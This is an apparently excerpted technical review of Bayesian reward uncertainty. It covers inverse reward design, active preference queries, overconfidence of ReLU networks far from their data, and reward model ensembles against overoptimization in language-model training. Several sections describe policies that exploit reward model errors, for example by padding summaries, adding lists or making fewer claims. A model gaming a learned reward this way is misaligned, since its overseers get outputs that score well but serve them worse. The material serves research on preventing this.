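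Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step rule much more reliable, and this choice affected their results more than the reference point did. They suspect this is because the planner samples a limited number of reward functions. Suppose a map has three new terrains, each with an independent 50% chance of being harmful, and the planner draws ten reward functions. There is a 99.7% chance that every terrain is harmful in at least one of the ten, but only a 74% chance that at least one of the ten makes all three harmful at once. The step-by-step rule is too pessimistic about individual routes, but this pessimism compensates for a poor approximation of the posterior.

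#### Certain harm against uncertain benefit

A planner can also subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected reward. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, warns that a large multiple could lead an agent to choose a harmful action because its reward is certain. Suppose the intended action has an expected reward of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and the harmful one is certain to have a reward of −5. If the planner subtracts 100 times the variance, one of the settings Liampas tested, the intended action scores −9 and the planner chooses the harmful one. If it subtracts the variance only once, the intended action scores 0.9 and the planner chooses it.

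### Asking instead of avoiding

A person can tell the robot whether something unfamiliar is gold or lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be key to using their posterior well, and later work on active inverse reward design developed them. In that work, the machine shows a person several reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. It chooses the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

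Liampas extends this from one environment to batches. The robot moves in grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with its own features. For every question, a person chooses the best reward function separately in each environment, because a function that works well in one may fail in another. The posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next, and a risk-averse planner controls the robot in the meantime.

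| Method | Answers used to update the posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | About 50 | Close to optimal, but never found the exact reward |
| Batches of 5, five questions each | 30 | Found the exact reward |
| Batches of 5, one question each | 15 | Found the exact reward |
| Batches of 10, three questions each | 10 | Found the exact reward |
| Batches of 5, with features added over time | About 40 | Reached optimal performance |

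The same question is more informative when a person answers it in several environments, because two reward functions that lead to the same route on one map may lead to different routes on another. With a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior never settled on one reward.

These experiments also show how caution and asking complement each other. Early on, the risk-averse planner took much more predictable routes than a planner that maximized the expected reward, but it earned much less. The shortfall disappeared once the answers had left little uncertainty about the reward. Liampas calls this tendency to pass up safe and valuable routes "blindness to success" and considers it the most important flaw of these simple planning rules.

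The answers came from a program that knew the true reward. Liampas recognizes that people would find it hard to judge a list of weights and would need to see the resulting behaviour. The features in the last row were new only in that their values had been zero in the earlier environments. The list of weights had a place for them from the start. The experiment is good evidence that asking questions can settle the reward for an unseen feature, but it doesn't test what happens when the list has no place for the feature.

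#### Questions for language models

A similar method can choose which answers a language model's reward model should learn from. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation, which applies the idea behind the variance formula to a trained network. The paper computes it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights.

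Their method draws a set of weights from this posterior and picks the answer with the highest reward under those weights. It then chooses a rival by combining two scores. One is higher for stronger answers, and the other is higher when the model's prediction of which answer would win is less certain. The number α is the share given to the first score, so at α = 0 the method chooses the rival by uncertainty alone.

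| Accuracy on new comparisons | 1,400 training comparisons | 3,500 training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Chosen pairs, α = 0 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Chosen pairs, α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Chosen pairs, α = 1 | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Choosing the pairs helped in both experiments, but the gains are modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The first column averages three runs, while the second reports only one. With more data, the best results came from ignoring uncertainty when choosing the rival. Cercola and colleagues explain that exploring is less useful once the reward model is accurate enough. They trained a small language model with 70 million parameters and used another reward model in place of human raters.

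#### Questions that a machine never asks

These methods choose questions using the machine's own uncertainty estimates, so they tend not to ask about states where it is wrongly confident. Suppose the delivery robot can ask its owner to rate one more trip. If the noise variance is 1, the robot's model predicts that the answer will provide ½·log₂(1 + v) bits of information, where v is the predictive variance.

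| Trip | Expected information after 100 ratings | After 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Across grass | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| At 5 metres per second | 0.16 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Past the sleeping baby | 0.007 bits | 0.00007 bits |

After 100 ordinary trips, the robot asks about grass four times before it asks about the fast trip. After 10,000, it would ask about grass roughly 400 times first. A correct answer about the fast trip doesn't fix the linear model either. If the owner rates one fast trip −5 after the first 100 ratings, the model's prediction for the next fast trip falls only from 4.95 to 2.98, and its prediction for an ordinary trip falls to 0.60.

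The same problem affects the two medical answers. If a reward model represents 5 milligrams and 50 milligrams with nearly the same features, every set of last-layer weights gives the two answers almost equal rewards. The predicted chance of preferring either one is then close to 50%, with almost no variance, so a rule that selects the most uncertain rival ranks this pair last. The rule therefore gives no reason to ask a person about the pair, even though a person could quickly tell which answer is better.

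## Do neural networks become uncertain far from their data?

A robot that asks only when it is unsure needs its uncertainty to rise in unfamiliar states. The variance formula shows when this happens for a linear reward, but neural networks are harder to analyse. If a posterior over a network's weights automatically made reward predictions less certain far from the data, a designer would not need to choose a measure of distance or add more candidate rewards. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, so each result has to be adapted to reward prediction.

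### A straight line in every direction

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a number z and outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units divide the space of network inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no unit switches between these two cases, so the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

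*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that any ray from the origin eventually stays in a single region, where the output changes linearly along the ray. This happens because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a ray can't return to one it has left.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner again values a trip at 1.5x − 0.5x², where x is the speed in metres per second, and has rated trips at speeds of 1 and 2. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) fits both ratings and predicts a reward of 1 at every higher speed. If she also rates a trip at speed 3, subtracting another unit, max(0, x − 2), makes the network fit all three ratings. Its prediction then keeps falling by 1 for each extra metre per second and reaches −2 at speed 5, where the true reward is −5. In both cases the network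 continues the trend at the edge of its data.

In a classifier, the difference between two classes' outputs is also a straight line far along the ray. Unless the line is level, the difference grows without limit, so Hein and colleagues conclude that the probability of one class tends to 1 in almost every direction. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only makes this happen farther from the data.

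The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form. As a state gets further from the data, the probability a ReLU reward model gives to that state being better than any given familiar one therefore approaches 1 or 0. The predicted reward also has no limit, so in any direction where it keeps rising, some distant state will have a higher predicted reward than everything in the data.

Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Each unit in such a network responds only to inputs near a particular point, so far from all those points, every class gets nearly the same probability. Equal class probabilities indicate uncertainty, but the same network used as a reward model would predict a reward of 0, with no sign that this was a guess.

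Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, also stops the runaway growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained until they converge. Without normalization, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without bound for some training sets. With one normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average stays bounded for every training set. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the predictions of ordinary networks continued in a straight line, while those of normalized networks soon levelled off.

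Language models typically contain many such layers or a close variant, so the straight-line argument applies mainly to simpler reward networks. But a bounded prediction can still be confidently wrong. If a network fitted the robot's ratings at 1 and 2 metres per second and its predictions then levelled off near 1, it would be badly mistaken about the fast trip.

### A normal distribution over the weights

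All these networks have one fixed setting of the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead put a normal distribution over the weights of a ReLU classifier with two classes. If the output then has mean m and variance v, the predicted probability is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

A large variance pulls z towards 0 and the probability towards 50%. In the last region along a ray, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off at about 1.6 times the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, and the probability levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a normal distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to produce this limit. Centring the distribution on the trained weights leaves the preferred class unchanged,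 so the network loses no accuracy.

The limit may still be very close to 1. Suppose 100 people compare the robot's usual trip with staying at home, which gives a weight on speed of about 1.00 ± 0.22. As the speed increases, the predicted probability that someone prefers the trip levels off at 99.93%. After 10,000 comparisons, the limit differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰. The limit is more useful in a direction where the data don't determine the weight. A weight of 0.50 ± 0.71, like the one on paving when every street was also lit, gives a limit of about 75%, and more data of the same kind doesn't change it.

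The linear model's reward predictions also have a constant ratio of mean to standard deviation, which is the same for the fast trip (4.95 ± 0.50) as for an ordinary one. If this ratio is above two, a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from each predicted reward gets a cautious estimate that still rises with distance. A wider prior would lower the ratio, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also makes the network less confident near its training data.

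### Adding infinitely many units

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of units. Once a ray has entered its last region, no further unit switches on, so the model cannot represent a later change of direction.

Their remedy is to add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLUs, spaced evenly along each input and each with a tiny random weight. An input farther from the origin activates more of them, and their combined variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation grows faster than the mean, so z approaches 0 and all classes become equally probable in the limit. The added process has almost no variance near the data, which the designer centres on the origin. Because its mean is zero, the designer can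 attach it to a trained network without changing the network's average output.

The cautious estimate of a reward therefore eventually falls, however narrow the original posterior was. The table shows the linear model after 100 ratings at 1 metre per second, with and without an added variance of 0.01x³. The cautious estimates are two standard deviations below the mean.

| Speed | Original prediction | Cautious estimate | Prediction with added variance | Cautious estimate | True reward |
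|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 ± 0.14 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.95 ± 0.50 | 3.96 | 4.95 ± 1.22 | 2.50 | −5 |
| 10 | 9.90 ± 1.00 | 7.91 | 9.90 ± 3.32 | 3.27 | −35 |
| 20 | 19.8 ± 2.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 ± 9.2 | 1.5 | −170 |
| 100 | 99 ± 10 | 79 | 99 ± 100 | −102 | −4,850 |

A cautious planner using the original posterior would drive as fast as it could. The added variance would slow it to about 10 metres per second, which is still far too fast. The theorem guarantees caution only in the limit, and the scale the designer chooses for the added variance determines how soon that caution takes effect.

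Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the process to the network's hidden layers to increase uncertainty closer to the data. They measured how often each method misclassified unfamiliar images as familiar when it correctly accepted 95% of the familiar ones, and averaged the results over five collections of unfamiliar images.

| Training images | One network | Ensemble | Last-layer posterior | With the added process |
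|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| House numbers | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% |

The improvement over the last-layer posterior was large for handwritten digits and small for the other collections. Tuning the added variance on noise images as well reduced all four error rates further, but made the predicted probabilities for familiar images slightly less accurate.

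### Exact inference in very wide networks

A normal distribution centred on one trained network only approximates the posterior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses networks with infinitely wide hidden layers to test whether the exact posterior does better. If the weights are independent and suitably scaled, such a network is a Gaussian process, and the type of unit determines its kernel. The formulas for Gaussian processes then give the exact posterior.

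D'Angelo and Henning begin with a thought experiment in which there are only two candidate functions, and they differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains anywhere, including far from the data. High uncertainty about new inputs therefore has to come from the choice of candidates and prior, not from Bayes' rule alone.

In D'Angelo and Henning's main experiment, the training data form two clusters in a plane. With a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty is low in the clusters and rises around them. Infinitely wide networks of cosine units give nearly the same result. Radial basis function units also do well, but their uncertainty falls again towards the edges of the plane. With ReLUs, uncertainty follows the shape of the data much less closely. D'Angelo and Henning then sampled the posteriors of networks of moderate width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,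 an accurate but slow method, and found similar patterns. This suggests that these patterns come from the prior rather than from a poor approximation of the posterior.

Under a squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, so uncertainty is low only where the data have reduced it. A ReLU kernel's prior variance grows with the size of the input, so a small unfamiliar input can have less uncertainty than a large familiar one. When D'Angelo and Henning trained infinitely wide ReLU networks on 1,000 images of two digits, one new image of a familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

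A ReLU kernel can still become uncertain far from its data if the network's units have bias terms, which are constants added to their inputs. Suppose the delivery robot uses an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and has 10,000 ratings at 1 metre per second. Without bias terms, the network is linear along every ray from the origin and predicts 5.00 ± 0.05 for the fast trip, just like the linear model. With bias terms, and a prior variance of 1 for every weight and bias, it predicts 2.04 ± 2.39, because units can switch on at any speed and the posterior includes functions that bend between 1 and 5 metres per second. The true reward of −5 is then about three standard deviations from the prediction instead of 200.

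Priors that help a network generalize can also make it confident far from its data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a repeating curve, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a kernel that assumes the curve repeats. The second had a lower average squared error on new data from the same range (0.014 versus 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside that range. This is appropriate if the curve keeps repeating. The linear reward model's confidence about the fast trip also comes from its prior.

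### What recent tests find

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial data with two features and two classes. The training data become sparse beyond a distance of 20 or 30 from the origin, and some test points were about 100 or 700 to 1,000 away. At these points, the ReLU methods, including an ensemble, almost always gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty. Replacing ReLUs with units whose output is bounded helped only sometimes.

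This result is weaker evidence against reward ensembles than it appears. Grefsrud and colleagues measure how much the predicted probabilities vary between networks. If one network outputs 50 and another outputs 500, both assign a probability of almost 1, so the probabilities barely differ. If those outputs were rewards, the disagreement would be very large.

The Gaussian process also failed in one test. When Grefsrud and colleagues made the two classes statistically identical, the prior variance that the method estimated from the data quickly approached zero, leaving almost no uncertainty anywhere. A reward learner that estimates its prior variance from ratings that hardly differ could likewise become confident about every new state.

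Gaps between training points are a separate problem. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) points out that common approximations to the posterior over weights often underestimate uncertainty there. It instead proposes a prior over the distribution that generates the data, so a designer must specify what unobserved data might look like. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks to map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Their outputs varied widely for inputs between 0 and 1, but adding a little noise to the training inputs made the outputs much more consistent.

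Other tests are more favourable to Bayesian networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that, after training on 5,000 images or fewer, Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar images better than their fixed-weight counterparts. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a Bayesian network's range of predictions was 1.9 times as wide outside its training range as inside it. A version with 65% fewer parameters had a range almost twice as wide again outside the data. Uncertainty rose in both networks, but its size depended heavily on the approximation.

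### Inputs that never varied

The result of Izmailov and colleagues that weights on always-black pixels keep their prior holds for networks of any depth. It requires the prior to treat such a weight, w, as independent of all the others. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior(all weights) = prior(w) × posterior(other weights)

The delivery robot's grass sensor reads 0 on every training trip, so an exact posterior keeps all the prior uncertainty about the sensor's weights. If an input is constant but nonzero, the same holds for a particular combination of its weight and the unit's bias.

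Ordinary training loses this uncertainty because it looks for the single most probable set of weights. The ratings don't affect the grass weight, but weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 100,000 steps reduce the grass weight to 0.7% of its starting value. The trained network predicts almost the same reward for grass as for a path. An ensemble trained this way has the same problem, since the grass weight shrinks to almost zero in all its members.

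Ignoring a new input is more useful for a classifier than for a cautious reward learner. When Izmailov and colleagues added fog to images of digits or changed their brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed more than 90% accurate.

Random weights can also change the average predicted reward. Suppose a network has one unit, max(0, speed + w·grass), and the posterior for w is still 0 ± 1. At 1 metre per second, the average prediction across grass is 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The average is above the path's reward of 1 because the unit turns every negative value into zero, so a planner that ignored the spread would choose grass over the path.

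The Laplace approximation used by Kristiadi and colleagues avoids this side effect. It keeps the trained network's output as the mean and calculates the variance from how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Even after weight decay reduces w to zero, changing w would still change the prediction for grass, so the prediction is 1.00 ± 1.00.

This works only if the posterior includes the first layer. With w fixed at zero, grass and paths produce the same features, so a posterior over only the last layer gives both the same uncertainty.

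### Which kinds of novelty a Bayesian network registers

The table compares the linear model with the infinitely wide ReLU network, including bias terms, after 10,000 ratings that average 1. As before, the example of a broken correlation is the robot trained on paved, lit streets.

| Kind of state | Linear model | Wide ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar trip | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Unseen feature (grass) | 1.00 ± 1.00 | 1.01 ± 0.66 |
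| Broken correlation (unlit street) | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.81 ± 0.59 |
| Farther value (fast trip) | 5.00 ± 0.05 | 2.04 ± 2.39 |
| Unrecorded difference (sleeping baby) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

An exact posterior over all the network's parameters keeps the robot uncertain about grass and unlit streets. If the network has bias terms, this posterior also adds the uncertainty about speed that the linear model lacks. These results depend on the prior, and exact inference is too slow for large networks. A posterior over only the last layer keeps uncertainty about an unseen feature or a broken correlation only if the earlier layers have preserved the difference between the new state and the training data. When a familiar feature takes a value far outside its training range, the standard deviation of the last-layer model's prediction may grow no faster than the predicted reward.

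Ordinary training often discards such differences. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could identify dogs as unfamiliar. A standard measure of distance between features ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random airplane, cat or truck only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

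A posterior over the weights can't help with the trip past the sleeping baby either, because the network receives the same inputs as on an ordinary trip.

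## Does the uncertainty survive a search for high reward?

The delivery robot comes across grass and unlit streets by chance, but a language model trained on a learned reward reaches unfamiliar states because training moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Some answers get high scores because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. A harder search finds more of the overrated answers. Overoptimization happens when the search goes so far that the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

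### How a search finds errors

The simplest search is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores all but one in 1,000 correctly. Those rare answers have a flaw that makes their true reward −5, but the reward model scores them 5.

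| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average learned reward of the choice | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 512 | 40% | 3.8 | −0.2 |

With 512 answers to choose from, the selected answer is on average worse than one picked at random, even though its average learned reward is the highest in the table. Testing the reward model on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the problem, because only 0.2% of pairs include a flawed answer.

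Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which then serves as the policy. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the learned reward r for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to total 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* points out that errors in r therefore have an exponential effect, which grows as λ shrinks. In the example, flawed answers make up 1% of the policy's output at λ = 2, 8% at λ = 1 and 75% at λ = 0.5.

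A good uncertainty estimate could prevent this. If an ensemble's scores for a flawed answer average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, subtracting two standard deviations gives −1, and the search will usually choose something else. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the result is 4.6, and the search picks a flawed answer almost whenever one exists. The estimate therefore has to be accurate for the few answers the search selects, and accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that.

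### Twenty-five reward models

Early results with ensembles of language-model reward models conflicted. Gleave and Irving reported negative results in 2022 and suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization, but they tested this with synthetic preference labels.

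In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source.

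The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new data of the familiar kind. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about answers selected for high reward. When one model picked the best of several answers, the others scored that answer lower than it did, and those with a different pretraining seed scored it much lower. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially when λ was small.

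Ensemble members disagree more about the answers that a search finds, as the case for ensembles requires. But members that share a pretraining run show only part of this disagreement.

#### Combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in both seeds or only in the fine-tuning seed. Comparisons don't determine where zero reward lies, so each member could add a different constant to its rewards for a prompt. If one member scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 101 and 103, the lower score for each answer comes from the first member, and the second has no influence on the minimum. The constants also create a large spread unrelated to uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this effect with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty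 and warns that designers often overlook it.

The largest reward models then chose from up to 64 Reddit summaries. An even larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

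Varying the pretraining seed thus removed about a third of the single models' losses. The ensemble performed about equally well using the mean score, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out the members' separate errors, with little added by penalizing their disagreement, as in the plant-watering experiments of Mohammedalamen and Bowling.

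Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther from the original model than best-of-N did, and overoptimization became visible as the larger reward model's scores fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models, less often but still in many cases with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and least often with ensembles that didn't, where it happened only with the smallest reward models. But the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared their errors. When PaLM 2, a different language model, evaluated the answers instead, the ensembles still did better than single models, but every group showed more overoptimization.

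### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' writing that none of the ensembles prevented. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained a list. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of reward models pretrained with different seeds, about half of the policy's answers contained a list. Training against a single member had the same result for three of the five members.

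Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. In the consistency task, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded this strategy, and ensembles helped little on that task.

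Like the delivery robot's fast trip, a summary twice as long as those in the data lies outside the range the ensemble was trained on. If every member has learned a small positive weight for length, they all give long summaries high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are often uncertain near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. A search moves the policy away from that boundary into areas where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. They call ensembles not "distance-aware" and expect the same problem with other methods that aren't, such as dropout. They recommend methods that explicitly represent how far an answer is from the preference data.

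The list example is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because two of the five members did not reach the same level and the ensemble used the mean score. A rule that gave more weight to the lowest scores might have limited the lists, but it could not have prevented the changes that every member rewarded.

#### When adding members helps

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows mathematically when a larger ensemble solves the problem. Suppose each member is an independent result of the same random training procedure, and let r̄ be the average reward over every result the procedure could produce. As the number of members n grows, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy trained on r̄, and the difference in their true reward shrinks as 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the best possible policy if r̄ equals the true reward, but otherwise adding members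 doesn't remove the bias in r̄.

This helps explain the results of Eisenstein and colleagues. When only the fine-tuning seed varies, r̄ includes every error due to the single pretraining run. Varying the pretraining seed averages out those errors too, but not errors from the preference data or the network design, which all 25 models shared.

The guarantee can also be very loose. In the worst case, the bound on the difference contains a factor of exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible absolute reward. For M = 5, this factor is about 22,000 at λ = 1 and about 970 million at λ = 0.5. A harder search may therefore need a far larger ensemble, even when the members' errors are independent. The paper's experiments do not test ensembles.

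### Heads, adapters and dropout

Training several complete language models is expensive, so designers often estimate uncertainty by varying only part of a model. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to do this:

- A Bayesian linear head uses the variance formula on fixed features from a language model.
- A head ensemble puts several small networks on top of the same fixed features and pulls each one towards its own random starting weights.
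- An adapter ensemble gives each member a small set of trainable changes to all the layers.
- Dropout randomly switches off some of the final features and measures how much the reward varies. Here the reward comes from how much more probable fine-tuning has made an answer.

The Bayesian head leaves out the factor k = p(1 − p), which normally gives easy comparisons less weight, because recomputing it after every update would take too long. Since k is never above 0.25, leaving it out makes the standard deviation at most half what it would be with k in directions that the data cover well. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant could correct for this, but would overstate the uncertainty in directions that the data don't cover.

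Each method gives a range for every reward, and a prediction counts as confident when the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 60 of them confidently, and 5 of its 20 errors are confident. Its score is

60/(80 + 0.2·20) − 5/(20 + 0.2·80) = 0.58

The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it with one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both did much better when they started from models that had already learned to predict rewards from about 26 million comparisons than when they started from general-purpose language models. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters or dropout, which can change the features during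 training. This fits the idea that a posterior over the last layer is only as good as the features beneath it. The scores improved less and less as the models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

All four methods gave fairly accurate ranges on the test comparisons, which came from a different collection than the training data. But *RewardUQ* deliberately ran no search against these rewards, to assess the uncertainty estimates separately from the details of policy training. The results therefore can't show whether the ranges would stay wide enough for the answers a search selects. The 25 models of Eisenstein and colleagues were also almost equally accurate before a search revealed differences between them.

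### Networks that predict their own variance

A single network can also output both a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network on ordinary comparisons. It replaces the fixed reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and averages the predicted probability over that distribution. Training lowers the variance when the means predict a comparison correctly and raises it when they predict it wrongly.

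This variance mainly describes noise, so it can stay large when people disagree, no matter how many comparisons they make. For a new kind of answer, there are no comparisons that could raise the variance, so the network extrapolates it, just as it does the mean. In the medical example, the dangerous answer may therefore get nearly the same mean and variance as the safe one. *RewardUQ* classifies the predicted variance as noise for a similar reason. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the randomness of each choice already accounts for the noise, and any uncertainty about the reward itself comes from a lack of data.

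Sun and colleagues report that their model's uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar data (mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese questions) than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five had similar uncertainty on all of them. But they measure uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, not by s itself, and in this test the other answers come from the same data set. A model that gives all the legal answers similar scores will therefore appear uncertain about them, even if each s is small.

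The same measure has a weakness in a search for high reward, because it treats an answer with an exceptionally high score as almost certain when its overlap with other answers is small. If every s is 1, two answers with the same mean have an overlap of 1, which falls to 0.61 when the means differ by 2 and to 0.04 when they differ by 5. During training, Sun and colleagues compare each answer with the policy's earlier ones, so a new kind of high-scoring answer gets its smallest penalty when it first appears.

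The method still worked well in the reinforcement learning experiment. At its best, the policy's answers beat GPT-4o's 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 47.0% to 50.3% for ensembles of five. Performance peaked after 960 training steps, compared with 640 for the ordinary model. Subtracting a multiple of s instead of the overlap worked less well. The experiment is evidence that the penalty delays overoptimization, but it doesn't establish that the penalty works by detecting a lack of data.

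#### Two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explicitly use the variance to represent disagreement between people. They study a slightly different formula, in which the normal distribution accounts for all the noise. They show that comparisons can't determine its mean and variance separately, because doubling every μ and every s leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

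Their remedy is to add two labels to individual answers, which state whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal quantiles of the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If it passes the first only 69% of the time and the second still 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

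With enough data, the estimated s approaches the true amount of disagreement, which may be large, whereas epistemic uncertainty would approach zero. The proof also covers only the kinds of prompts and answers that appear in the data.

With a 3-billion-parameter language model and one of the four training sets, the two labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger reward model or the language-model judge that provided the labels. In best-of-N sampling, choosing by a low quantile of the predicted reward led to better answers than choosing by the mean. So avoiding answers that people disagree about can be useful in a search, even when the variance gives little information about unfamiliar answers.

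#### Confidence as a separate output

A network can also learn to output its confidence in a preference directly. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give their network N example comparisons along with each new pair. The network returns a distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer, with a mean and a concentration τ. A higher τ means more confidence. They prove that if the network could fit each training comparison separately, the best concentration with their standard prior would be

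τ = 2 + N/λ

where λ here is the weight on staying close to the prior. At λ = 1, this gives 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen. The formula contains the number of examples but nothing about how closely they resemble the new pair, so this training objective gives no direct reason to be less confident about unfamiliar answers. A real network can't fit every comparison separately, so its confidence will vary somewhat between pairs.

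### Fewer and simpler reasons for a high score

Another approach tries to keep the reward model from learning misleading features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as θ·Φ, where θ lists how strongly each of many hidden factors is present in an answer and Φ lists the factors' weights. Both are random and non-negative, and their priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors should affect any one score.

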